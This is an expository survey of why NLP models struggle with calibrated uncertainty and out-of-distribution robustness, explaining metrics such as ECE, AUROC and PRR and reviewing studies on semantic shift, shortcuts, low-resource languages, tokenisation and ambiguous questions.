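# Why reliable uncertainty and out-of-distribution robustness are hard to obtain in natural language processing

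## What do reliable uncertainty and robustness mean, and how are they measured?

Natural language processing (NLP) systems read, classify and produce human language. Nearly all of them now use neural networks that return probabilities, such as a 94% chance that an email is spam or a 3% chance that the next word is "bank". A system's uncertainty is reliable when these probabilities match how often it is right. A system is robust when it keeps working on text unlike the text it learned from. Both properties matter when someone has to decide whether to act on an output or check it by hand, and systems often lack one or both. Researchers have blamed the nature of language data, ambiguity in the tasks, free-form output, network architecture, learned representations, training objectives and the use of parameters. Each explanation concerns a particular failure, so we need to define and measure each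 failure before we can identify its causes.

### Models that return probabilities

A classifier takes an input and returns a probability for each label in a fixed set. The network computes one raw score per label, called a logit. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each exponential by the sum of all of them, so that the results are positive and add up to one. A sentiment classifier might return 0.9 for "positive" and 0.1 for "negative". The label with the largest probability is the prediction, and that probability is the usual measure of confidence.

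A language model does much the same with a far larger label set. From the tokens so far (words or pieces of words) it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Generation picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is therefore a product:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

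Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) distinguish confidence from uncertainty in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. Confidence applies to one particular answer, while uncertainty describes the spread of possible answers to a question. Because generation usually samples at random, a model with little overall uncertainty can still produce an unlikely answer, and confidence in that answer should be low.

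Models acquire these probabilities in stages. In pre-training, a network learns to predict missing or upcoming tokens in a very large body of text. A language model trained only to predict the next token is called a base model. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples from one task, such as reviews with sentiment labels. Most modern text classifiers are built this way. Post-training trains a base model further on instructions, human preferences or rewards, which turns it into something like a chat assistant.

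### Calibration

A model is calibrated when its confidence agrees with its rate of success: of all predictions with confidence 0.8, 80% are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition as

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1,

where Ŷ is the predicted label, Y the true label and P̂ the confidence. No finite test set can settle whether this holds exactly, because confidence varies continuously and few predictions share a value. The usual substitute is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of predictions in each:

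ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · | accuracy_b − confidence_b |

If a model makes ten predictions with confidence 0.9 and gets seven right, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy is 0.2. If it makes another ten with confidence 0.6 and gets six right, the gap is 0. Each group holds half the predictions, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

The absolute value in ECE hides whether the model is overconfident or underconfident, as *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) notes. Seven right out of ten at confidence 0.5 would produce the same gap of 0.2, this time from too little confidence. Errors in opposite directions within one bin can also cancel. The common form of ECE uses only the top label's probability. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) distinguishes top-label calibration from the stricter condition that the probabilities of all the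 labels be right.

Calibrated confidence in each part of a task also does not guarantee calibrated confidence in the whole. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows this for agents, systems in which a language model takes many steps towards a goal. Suppose an agent takes two steps, each with confidence 0.9 and each right 90% of the time. Both steps succeed in 80% of runs if their failures never coincide, and in 90% if they always do. The step confidences are the same in both cases, so they are not enough to determine how often the whole run succeeds.

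Much of the modern concern with calibration comes from Guo and colleagues, who compared an old five-layer network with a newer 110-layer one on a standard set of images. The old network's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The newer network was more accurate, but its confidence was well above its accuracy. They also reported miscalibration on document classification. Miscalibration is not inevitable in large networks, since *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* found later families of image models that were both highly accurate and well calibrated.

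### Discrimination

A model can be perfectly calibrated and still not help users decide which answers to check. If 65% of its answers are right and it gives every answer a confidence of 0.65, its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, but its confidence scores don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) give this example of a constant score in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* and criticize papers for often reporting ranking ability as calibration. Ranking ability, or discrimination, is how well a score assigns higher uncertainty to wrong answers than to right ones, or to unfamiliar inputs than to familiar ones. It depends only on the order of the scores.

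The most common measure of discrimination is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is what random guessing would give, and 1 is perfect separation. The twenty predictions above contain thirteen right answers and seven wrong ones, which makes 91 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 28 pairs, the wrong one does in 18, and 45 are ties. AUROC is therefore (28 + 22.5) / 91, or about 0.55, barely better than chance. Lowering every 0.9 to 0.7 would reduce ECE to zero but leave AUROC at 0.55, because the order of the predictions would not change.

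For generated text many researchers prefer the prediction rejection ratio (PRR). The idea is to discard the most uncertain answers step by step and plot the average quality of what remains. *ReDAct* (2026) writes the ratio in terms of areas under such curves:

PRR = (A_score − A_random) / (A_oracle − A_random)

The oracle rejects the worst answers first. PRR is 1 for rejection in the oracle's order, 0 for random rejection, and negative when good answers are rejected first. In the running example, rejecting the ten answers at 0.6 raises accuracy among the rest only from 0.65 to 0.70, whereas the oracle would reach 1.00 after seven rejections. With ties broken at random, PRR over the first half of the curve is about 0.09.

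Unlike AUROC, PRR works with graded quality scores as well as right-or-wrong labels, which makes it better suited to translation and summarisation, as *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) explains. That paper stops the curve at 50% rejection because discarding more would be impractical in almost any application. *ReDAct* uses the same cut-off because heavy rejection inflates the quality of the remaining outputs. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) mentions reports of artifacts beyond that point but leaves their analysis to later work. PRR values from papers with different cut-offs are not directly comparable.

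### Two kinds of uncertainty

Calibration and discrimination do not measure why a model is uncertain. Researchers usually distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which remains however much training data there is because the input allows several outcomes, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's lack of knowledge and could be reduced with more data. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) gives tomorrow's temperature as an example of aleatoric uncertainty and the seventh decimal place of the square root of 2 as an example of epistemic uncertainty. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, answered 6 when the digit is 5, and suitable training data would remove this uncertainty.

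To put numbers on the two kinds, researchers usually compare several versions of a model. An ensemble is a set of networks for the same task with different parameter values θ, often the result of separate training runs. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, treat its members as samples from the range of parameter settings that the training data leave plausible, and use the identity

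H[ E_θ p(y | x, θ) ] = E_θ H[ p(y | x, θ) ] + I(y; θ | x)

H is entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, which measures in bits how spread out a distribution is. A certain outcome has 0 bits and a fair coin has 1 bit. The left side of the equation is the total uncertainty, the entropy of the ensemble's average prediction. The expected entropy is the average of the members' individual entropies, and it counts as aleatoric uncertainty. The remainder is the mutual information between the answer and the parameters, which measures how far the members disagree and counts as epistemic uncertainty.

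Suppose two equally weighted models each assign probabilities to two labels. On one input, they return (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). The average is (0.5, 0.5), so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each model's prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits, which leaves 0.53 bits of mutual information. On another input, both models return (0.5, 0.5). The total is again 1 bit, but the expected entropy is also 1 bit, so the mutual information is zero. The averaged prediction alone would not distinguish these inputs. However, the method misses errors on which the models agree. If both return (0.9, 0.1) and both are wrong, the mutual information, which is the epistemic term, is still zero.

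For large language models, the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is disputed, and the first difficulty is the average over the parameters θ. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) states that the mutual information with the parameters has no tractable estimator at the scale of language models, and mainly uses a variance-based measure for the epistemic part. In practice, most people use one set of parameters. The average over θ then has a single term, so the total equals the expected entropy and the mutual information is zero for every input. Uncertainty about an obscure chemist's birthplace is therefore counted as aleatoric, even though one encyclopaedia entry in the training data might have removed it.

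*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) defines epistemic uncertainty in a way that doesn't require an ensemble. For a calibrated model, epistemic uncertainty is the reducible part of the training loss, meaning the information about the next token that the context contains but the model's prediction fails to capture. This quantity is an average over a whole body of text, so it doesn't give a score for an individual question.

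Other researchers keep the parameters fixed and vary the prompt. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a version that generates several clarifications of a question and compares the answers. Disagreement between answers to different clarifications points to ambiguity in the question, so the paper labels the mutual information "aleatoric" and the entropy that remains within each clarification "epistemic". *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) uses the same labels but warns that a clarification may not fully resolve the ambiguity. The algebra is the same as in the ensemble method, but the labels are swapped, so "epistemic" scores in ensemble papers and clarification papers measure different quantities.

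A more basic difficulty would remain even with unlimited computing power. Liang and colleagues, following earlier work by Hüllermeier and Waegeman, stress that the boundary between reducible and irreducible uncertainty depends on the inputs and models under consideration. Two classes that overlap on one feature may separate once a second feature is available, so uncertainty that looked irreducible was due to missing information. Similarly, adding a current forecast to the prompt removes much of the uncertainty about tomorrow's temperature. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty in Natural Language Processing*, even write that the two kinds have no clear distinction and are hard to decouple. The distinction is still useful for asking what more data could fix, but estimates of each kind need to be reported with what the method held fixed and what it varied.

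### Where uncertainty scores come from

The scores that need the least computation use the output probabilities directly: the largest softmax value, the entropy over labels or tokens, or the probability of a whole answer. Ensembles use disagreement between networks, and dropout sampling imitates an ensemble by running one network several times with different units switched off at random. Distance methods compare the network's internal vector for an input (its position in feature space) with the vectors of training examples, on the assumption that unfamiliar inputs are far from them. Agreement methods sample several answers to the same question and measure how similar they are; one such method, semantic entropy, first groups the answers by meaning. Finally, a user can prompt the model to state its confidence. This requires no access to the network's internals, but Shorinwa and colleagues illustrate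 the need for caution with a model that gave a wrong figure for the lowest temperature on record in Antarctica and, when asked, put its confidence at 100%.

### Accuracy, calibration and detection under shift

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same distribution as the training data and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. OOD inputs may differ from the training data in topic, style, language or many other ways. "Robustness" to such shifts can mean any of three things. Accuracy under shift, which is OOD robustness in the strict sense, means that the model still answers correctly on OOD inputs. Calibration under shift means that the model's confidence still matches its accuracy on OOD inputs, even if that accuracy has dropped. Detection means that some score separates OOD inputs from ID inputs, whether or not the model's answers are correct.

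Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sentiment classifier trained on film reviews has confidence 0.9 on every new film review and is right 90% of the time. On product reviews, its confidence and accuracy are the same. It remains accurate and calibrated, but its confidence cannot distinguish product reviews from film reviews, so the AUROC for detecting the shift is 0.5. On sarcastic posts, confidence stays at 0.9 while accuracy drops to 60%. Confidence again fails to detect the shift, and the failure is more harmful here because nothing distinguishes the inputs on which ECE has risen to 0.30. On reviews in an unfamiliar dialect, confidence is always 0.6 and accuracy is 60%. The classifier is less accurate but still calibrated, and its confidence separates these reviews perfectly from the film reviews. Success on one of accuracy, calibration and detection therefore does not guarantee success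 on the others. Detection can even do harm by itself, because a system that refuses every input it flags as OOD also withholds the answers it would have got right.

Calibration on familiar text also doesn't guarantee calibration on unfamiliar text. To correct miscalibration, Guo and colleagues recommend temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number chosen on held-out data. They state that this method assumes training, validation and test data come from the same distribution. Shifted inputs break that assumption, so the chosen number may be wrong for them.

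Malinin and Gales test error detection and OOD detection in separate experiments on translation and speech recognition. Research on large language models has mostly looked at errors. Of the 159 papers that Liang and colleagues surveyed, 146 test whether an uncertainty score predicts correct answers, and 81 of those report only ranking measures. Only three papers test whether a score picks out inputs that are unanswerable, ambiguous or out of distribution. A high AUROC for a large language model is therefore usually evidence that the score separates right answers from wrong ones, but little evidence that it would rise on unfamiliar text.

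## Which features of language data make unfamiliar inputs hard to recognise?

To recognise an unfamiliar input, a system needs some measure of how far the input lies from its training data. Images offer a natural but imperfect starting point, because pixel values are numbers and a slightly darker photograph of a cat still shows a cat. Text, by contrast, consists of discrete symbols. No word lies halfway between "always" and "never", and inserting one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Networks convert words into continuous vectors, but these need not change smoothly along a text. Ulmer (2024), in *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing*, plots the vectors that BERT, a widely used pre-trained text encoder, computes for two sentences by Alan Turing, and they change erratically from one token to the next. Ulmer argues that this rules out techniques designed for time series, which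 assume a limit on how fast the data can change.

Text also contains many new words and word combinations even when its source has not changed. In a typical collection of text, around half of the distinct words occur only once. New combinations of familiar words are even more common. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ ten-word strings, and although only a tiny fraction of them make sense, most long sentences from the same source as a model's training data are still new to it. A useful detector has to ignore this ordinary novelty and respond only when the distribution has changed. All this makes it plausible that detection is harder for text, but neither word counts nor Ulmer's plot measures how much harder.

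### One word that reverses the meaning

Suppose a sentiment classifier's training set contains the positive review "I would recommend this film to anyone," and the classifier then receives two new reviews, "I would not recommend this film to anyone" and "Everybody should see it." A simple similarity measure divides the number of distinct words two texts share by the number of distinct words across both. The negated review shares seven of eight words with the training review, a similarity of 0.875, while the other shares none, a similarity of 0. A system that relied on this measure would label the negated review positive and flag the other as unfamiliar. Both decisions would be wrong, because the measure compares wording and the label depends on meaning.

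Modern networks compare learned vectors instead of word lists, and those vectors can encode negation, but small edits that reverse a text's meaning are still hard to detect. In 2020 Kaushik and colleagues asked crowdworkers to change IMDB film reviews as little as possible while reversing their sentiment. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, tested whether uncertainty scores could tell the edited reviews from ordinary ones. A classifier's confidence reached an AUROC of 0.64, and a language model's score for how probable the text was reached 0.54, close to guessing. They also trained a word-count classifier on examples of both kinds, which a real detector would not have. It reached only 0.78, although the same procedure scored at least 0.97 on each of the seven other challenge sets in the comparison.

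These edits leave most of a review intact, so topic and length can't explain much of the result. The result is fairly good evidence that small edits cause detection to fail, but showing that the reversal of meaning matters would require a comparison with equally small edits that preserve the sentiment. Whether the edited reviews should count as OOD is also debatable, because IMDB already contains plenty of negative reviews.

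### Background shift and semantic shift

Arora and colleagues propose a definition that depends on the task. They divide the features of a text x into semantic features φ_s(x), which help to predict the label y, and background features φ_b(x), which do not:

p(φ_b(x) | y) = p(φ_b(x)), but p(φ_s(x) | y) ≠ p(φ_s(x))

Background shift is a change in features that don't determine the label, such as style, genre or dialect. For example, film reviews and book reviews use similar words of praise, but "book" replaces "movie". Semantic shift is a change in features that do determine the label. The clearest case is a class that was absent from training, as when a flight-booking system receives a request for meal vouchers. Whether a change is background or semantic depends on the task. A new topic is a background shift for a sentiment classifier but a semantic shift for a topic classifier.

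Other fields define these shifts slightly differently. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses "covariate shift" when the inputs change but their relation to the labels does not, and reserves "semantic shift" for new classes. By that definition, the minimally edited reviews are not a semantic shift, but Arora and colleagues count them as one because the edits change which words accompany which label.

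Their main experiment compares two detectors on 14 pairs of English datasets. The first uses the largest softmax probability of RoBERTa, a BERT-like encoder, after fine-tuning on the familiar dataset. The second uses the perplexity of GPT-2, a small language model fine-tuned on the familiar text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so it is high for text that the model assigns low probability. Some of the pairs involve SNLI, MNLI and RTE, which are datasets for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a hypothesis follows from a premise.

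| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Shift | AUROC, confidence | AUROC, perplexity | Accuracy change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, 5 classes | News, 36 other classes | semantic | 0.79 | 0.60 | – |
| Wikipedia, 4 classes | Wikipedia, 10 other classes | semantic | 0.89 | 0.75 | – |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | Business reviews (Yelp) | background | 0.58 | 0.99 | +0.6 |
| Inference (SNLI) | Inference (RTE) | background | 0.79 | 0.95 | −22.6 |
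| Inference (MNLI) | Inference (RTE) | background | 0.77 | 0.68 | −8.3 |

Confidence was the better detector on both semantic pairs. Perplexity was better on all 12 background pairs except the one in the last row, and averaged 0.88 against 0.67 for confidence.

Bayes' rule explains the pattern. A classifier estimates p(y | x), which is proportional to p(φ_s | y) · p(φ_b | y) · p(y) if the two groups of features are independent. The background factor is the same for every label, so it cancels. An ideal sentiment classifier therefore returns the same probabilities for "the best movie" and "the best book", so its confidence can't be used to detect the change of subject. Perplexity does respond to this change because it depends on every token.

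Two experiments by Arora and colleagues also give causal evidence for this, because each changes one kind of shift and leaves the rest mostly alone, which a comparison of two existing datasets cannot do. The first appended 25 to 200 words of unrelated text to film reviews, using Wikipedia text for the familiar set and online comments for the unfamiliar one. As the added text grew longer, perplexity separated the two sets better, while confidence was less sensitive to the length. The second removed news categories from the training set step by step, and detection by confidence improved. The cancellation holds only for an ideal classifier, though. A larger RoBERTa detected the shift from IMDB to Yelp much better than the small one, and Arora and colleagues speculate that it had learned some background features.

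Poor detection did no harm on Yelp, because RoBERTa was slightly more accurate there than on the film reviews it had trained on. Accuracy fell by 22.6 points from SNLI to RTE, so a weak detector does real harm in that case.

### Shifts that deployed systems meet

Translation services receive a lot of text that is very different from their training data. To study this problem, Malinin, Band and colleagues (2021) built a dataset, described in *Shifts*. They trained English-to-Russian systems mostly on news and parliamentary text, then tested them on news and on 3,000 sentences from Reddit, which contain slang, missing punctuation and spelling mistakes. A single network's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100, was 29.5 on news and 21.0 on Reddit. Using the improbability of the network's own translations to tell Reddit from news gave an AUROC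 of 0.79. An ensemble of three networks was barely better, with 21.5 BLEU on Reddit and an AUROC of 0.80. On the development set, which also pairs news with Reddit, the ensemble's AUROC was only 0.69. Detection scores can evidently vary considerably between samples, even when the type of shift is the same.

Malinin and colleagues attribute the lower translation quality to atypical language. This is likely part of the cause, but Reddit also differs from news in its subjects, and BLEU scores from different test sets are only loosely comparable. The dataset would allow a cleaner test, because Yandex's translators corrected the spelling, grammar and punctuation of the Reddit sentences before translating them. Running a system on both versions of each sentence would measure the effect of those mistakes alone.

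The same paper argues against testing robustness and OOD detection separately, because splitting data by source does not separate easy inputs from hard ones. A system may translate some Reddit posts well and struggle with a rare kind of news sentence.

For classification and related tasks, the main collection is BOSS. Yuan and colleagues (2023) created it in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* because they found that the shifts in earlier studies were often too easy. The shift from film reviews to Yelp, for example, caused no loss of accuracy. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) describes BOSS as covering sentiment, toxicity, inference, named entities and question answering, with one familiar dataset and three unfamiliar ones for each task. Results on the familiar and unfamiliar datasets correlate positively, according to *Risk Taxonomy, Mitigation, and Assessment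 Benchmarks of Large Language Model Systems* (2024). This doesn't show that better performance on familiar data causes robustness, because a generally stronger model would improve on both.

### Unfamiliar to which training data?

BOSS treats a dataset as OOD if it differs from the data used for fine-tuning. This works tolerably for a classifier fine-tuned on Amazon reviews, although its pre-training data may already have included text like the OOD datasets. It works much less well for a large language model. Yuan and colleagues found that small fine-tuned models did better on the familiar datasets, while large language models with a few examples in the prompt did better on the unfamiliar ones. The large models may have generalised better, or they may have been trained on many texts of the "unfamiliar" kind, perhaps including some of the test items. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these explanations.

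Much of the research on large language models doesn't establish whether the test inputs are unfamiliar to the models. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) explicitly assumes that its two OOD benchmarks are outside the distribution of the models it tests. *aiXamine* (2025), a suite of safety tests, includes film-review sentences in altered styles, with replacements such as "doth" for "do". This is a background shift from modern reviews, but "doth" is very likely familiar to a model trained on a large part of the web, which contains many copies of Shakespeare's works.

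When a developer doesn't disclose the training data, researchers need a substitute. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, used each language's share of pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, to estimate how much text in that language Meta's LLaMA3 models had trained on. This is reasonable for comparing languages, but researchers can't use it to tell whether the models trained on a particular document. Without the training data, outsiders can't establish which inputs are unfamiliar, so they can't test whether a model's uncertainty rises on them. Secrecy doesn't by itself make that uncertainty any worse. A result about a large language model on "OOD" text should at least name the dataset that the text is supposed to differ from.

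### Shortcuts

An unfamiliar input can look familiar because it contains a shortcut, a superficial cue that predicts the label in the training data but fails elsewhere. In natural language inference data, a hypothesis that repeats the words of the premise often follows from it, so a classifier can do well in training by counting shared words. The hypothesis "The baker thanked the judge" does not follow from the premise "The judge thanked the baker", but because every word matches, the classifier can be highly confident that it does.

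In 2019, McCoy and colleagues published HANS, a test of this weakness made of sentence pairs generated from templates. Arora and colleagues took the pairs with high word overlap in which the hypothesis does not follow, and tested whether a RoBERTa fine-tuned on MNLI was less confident on them than on MNLI examples. The classifier was about as confident on both, and its confidence separated the two sets with an AUROC of only 0.55. Separating them by GPT-2's perplexity gave an AUROC of 0.98.

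Perplexity probably achieved its AUROC of 0.98 by detecting the stilted style of the templates, which is a background feature. It might miss similar examples written in ordinary prose. It also did badly on other artificial tests. In one, swapping a word for its antonym makes the hypothesis nearly repeat the premise, and the AUROC was 0.05. Language models assign high probability to repetition, so the altered examples were scored as more familiar than the real ones. Reversing the score would have detected them, but nobody knows in advance when to reverse it.

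HANS supports the explanation that shortcuts cause confident errors, but it doesn't isolate shortcuts as the cause. Its sentence pairs differ from MNLI's in style, as the perplexity result confirms, and also in how reliably word overlap predicts the label. A direct test would train two classifiers on the same sentences and vary only that reliability.

The HANS figures come from small fine-tuned classifiers and shouldn't be assumed to hold for current systems. Recent evidence is less direct. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 decision models, which are language models fine-tuned to return a probability for each of a set of options. These models have 26 to 57 billion parameters, compared with 110 million for the smaller RoBERTa. On PAWS-X, where paired sentences share most of their words whether or not they mean the same thing, the models scored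 2.0 to 8.7 points lower in the four languages with human translations than in English. Across inference and sentiment tasks, moving from English to other languages lowered accuracy by 5.8 points on average but confidence by only 2.2. Confident errors about meaning therefore persist in much larger models. The study changed the language and not the cue, so it doesn't show whether shortcuts caused these errors.

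### Scarce data and under-resourced languages

Ulmer describes one way scarce data could make uncertainty estimates less reliable. The fewer training examples there are, the more models fit them equally well. These models may agree on text close to the training data but behave unpredictably elsewhere, and the training data provide no basis for choosing one that behaves well. Most of the world's 7,000 or so languages have far less text than English, so they are good candidates for studying this effect.

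Language models tend to be less well calibrated in languages with less web text. Zhou and colleagues gave human-translated multiple-choice questions to models from eight families, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. LLaMA3's expected calibration error was 0.05 in English and averaged 0.23 in 14 other languages. Seven of the eight families were better calibrated in English, and confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better in English for all eight. In a second test with 122 languages, LLaMA3's probabilities tended to be more accurate in languages with more web text, with a rank correlation of −0.59 between the amount of text and the error.

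*Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) cites earlier work by Ahuja and colleagues, who found worse calibration both in languages with little data and in languages structurally distant from English. These two properties often occur together, and languages differ in other ways too, so a correlation across languages can't isolate the effect of the amount of text. Comparing models within one family gives slightly better evidence of a cause. Qwen2.5, whose training data cover 29 languages, had an expected calibration error 5.5 points higher outside English, while the gap was only 1.6 points for Qwen3, whose data cover 119 languages. But Qwen3 also trained on twice as much text, and its developers made other changes.

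The direction of the error also varies. LLaMA3 was underconfident outside English, whereas Aya, a model designed for many languages, was overconfident in all of them, including English. Unfamiliar language therefore doesn't always produce overconfidence. ECE can also be low in an unfamiliar language. In Yoruba, LLaMA3's ECE was only 0.08, although it answered just 27% of four-option questions correctly, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

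Du and colleagues removed one major confounder by putting the same questions to their 25 models in each language. Every model was less accurate in all 13 other languages than in English. On average, accuracy fell by 3.5 points, but confidence fell by only 1.8. They then set a confidence threshold for each model so that 95% of the English answers above it were right. In Tamil, only 90% of the answers above the same threshold were right, which is twice the error rate in English. A stricter threshold can restore 95% accuracy, but it accepts only 60% of the Tamil answers, compared with 85% in English.

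The size of the loss depended on the model as well as the language. On the same Tamil questions, the eight decision models built on Qwen3.8 lost 15.4 points on average, while those built on Gemma 4, a Google model, lost 4.0. The measured loss also depended on how the questions were translated. On the same reading questions, the models' accuracy was 98.8% in English, 94.1% in a human translation and 97.7% in a translation by a language model. Du and colleagues suggest that machine translations are easier because they stay closer to the English wording. A benchmark that relies on machine translations will understate the loss.

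The best causal evidence on data scarcity comes from 81 controlled fine-tuning runs. A few thousand training examples in the target language reduced the large performance losses, so a lack of such examples is part of the cause. Neither adding more examples nor training all of the parameters eliminated the losses. Calibration was easier to repair than accuracy.

Later training can also cause miscalibration that is largely unrelated to how much text a language has. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) tracked models through instruction fine-tuning in well-resourced languages, using two benchmarks that cover 29 and 42 languages. Confidence rose markedly even in under-resourced languages, while accuracy improved little or not at all.

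The effect of a new language is easily confused with the effects of other changes in the data. Khallaf and Sharoff (2026), in *To Predict or Not to Predict?*, fine-tuned a multilingual BERT to separate simple from complex sentences in five languages. They tested it on sentences from Vikidia, an encyclopaedia for children, and the matching Wikipedia articles. Macro F1, an average over the two classes that combines missed cases and false alarms, fell from 0.83 to 0.68. The class scores for each language suggest that the new language was not the main reason. The score for French, which was in the training data, fell from about 0.86 to 0.66, while Spanish, which was not, scored 0.69 on the same kind of text. The labels had also changed. The training sentences were labelled with graded difficulty levels, whereas the encyclopaedia sentences were presumably labelled by the site they came from. Some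 Wikipedia sentences are simple, so part of the drop may be due to noise in the test labels.

Uncertainty scores also became less useful under this shift. On the original data, discarding the 10% of predictions with the lowest softmax confidence raised F1 from 0.81 to 0.85. On the new data, the gains were smaller and less stable. Filtering by distance from the training examples sometimes lowered performance on the remaining predictions, while scores averaged over repeated runs with dropout degraded less. Khallaf and Sharoff did not vary the amount of noise here, although they present the study as one of uncertainty in the presence of noise, so the results show only how the scores behave when domain, language and labels change together.

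### Tokenisation

A tokeniser splits text into tokens, the units that a language model processes. Developers usually choose these tokens based on how often character sequences occur in a large body of text. A common English word is then one token, while a misspelt English word or a word in a rarer language may be split into several fragments that carry little meaning alone. The model has to combine fragments that rarely appeared together in its training data, which could plausibly make its probabilities less reliable.

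The nearest available evidence comes from comparing scripts, because tokenisers often split non-Latin scripts more finely. Zhou and colleagues report that LLaMA3's expected calibration error averages 0.16 in Latin-script languages and 0.27 in the rest, but these averages can be reproduced only if Swahili and Yoruba, which use the Latin alphabet, are counted as non-Latin and English as Latin. Moving those two languages to the Latin group and leaving out English gives LLaMA3 averages of 0.18 for Latin-script languages and 0.31 for the rest. Aya's averages are 0.28 and 0.26, so it is slightly better calibrated in the non-Latin languages. Also leaving out Chinese, on which LLaMA3 did no better than guessing, gives non-Latin averages of 0.29 for LLaMA3 and 0.27 for Aya.

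Script is thus associated with worse calibration in LLaMA3 but not in the other model, and even in LLaMA3 it correlates with the amount of training text. Neither pattern shows that tokenisation affects calibration. Testing that would require training otherwise identical models on the same text with different tokenisers and comparing their calibration in each language.

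## How does ambiguity in a task affect uncertainty estimates?

Ambiguity can make uncertainty scores misleading even on text that closely resembles a model's training data. A model may spread its probability over several answers because it hasn't learned which one is right, or because several are right. It may also put most of its probability on one answer to a question too vague to have a single answer. A system should look up the answer in the first case, give an answer in the second, and ask what the user meant in the third, but most uncertainty methods return a single score that doesn't distinguish these cases.

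### One question asked three ways

"Which Baltic state has Riga as its capital?" has one right answer, Latvia. "Name one of the Baltic states" has three: Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. "Which Baltic state has that city as its capital?" can't be answered without knowing which city is meant.

Suppose a model can name the three Baltic states but not their capitals, and gives each state a probability of one third. On the first question, the entropy of its answers is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, and two thirds of its sampled answers are wrong. On the second question, the same probabilities give the same entropy, but none of the answers is wrong. Suppose a second model, which can also match the capitals to the states, receives the third question. It treats "that city" as Riga and answers "Latvia" with probability 0.95 and "Estonia" with probability 0.05. The entropy is only 0.29 bits, although nobody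 could know which city the user meant. If people checked only the answers with high entropy, they would check the second question needlessly and miss the third.

### Two opposite failures

*Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) tested uncertainty methods on 539 triplets of questions like these. The triplets were built from *MAQA* (2024), a dataset of questions that each have a list of correct answers. OpenAI's GPT-5 rewrote each question in two ways, one that only a single answer on the list fitted and one that any answer on the list would satisfy. It then removed a key detail from the single-answer version to make the unclear one. Graduate students checked all the questions. The unclear ones needed the most work. Of 592 candidates, the students edited 218 and rejected 26. Because the three versions share a topic and a format, comparing them gives better evidence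 about ambiguity than comparing unrelated datasets.

The study covers 16 uncertainty methods and five models (Llama 8B and 70B, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen2.5 14B and GPT-4.1). GPT-5 judged the responses and agreed with a human annotator on at least 98% of a sample for each type of question. The study measures performance by the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), with rejection stopped at 75%. The table shows the average PRR over the five models for five of the methods.

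| Method | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, plus unclear questions | All three types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Agreement between samples | 0.511 | 0.386 | 0.358 | 0.320 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Semantic Density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Two-step stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

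Semantic Density and two-step stated confidence were the two best methods when each question had one right answer, but they lost the most when several answers were right. Semantic Density measures how much of the probability of the sampled answers lies close in meaning to the model's main answer. In two-step stated confidence, the model first answers and then estimates the probability that its answer is correct. The average PRR of all 16 methods was lower in each of the other three settings than in the setting with one right answer.

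When several answers are right, uncertainty scores are too high. If N answers are equally good and a model gives each a probability of 1/N, the negative log-probability of any one of them is log N. This score grows with the number of good answers, even though the model gives no probability to bad ones. Methods based on agreement between sampled answers have a similar problem, because the samples differ when the model produces the full range of good answers. Methods that combine probability with agreement have both problems.

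Uncertainty scores are too low when a question is unclear. The models tested almost always answered such questions as though they had one meaning. The smaller Llama asked for clarification or declined to answer 3.5% of the time, Qwen did so 0.7% of the time, and the other three never did. When a model assumes one interpretation, its answer can be probable and its samples can agree, which keeps the uncertainty score low. Goloburda and colleagues show that Gemma's uncertainty scores were lower on unclear questions than on clear questions it answered wrongly.

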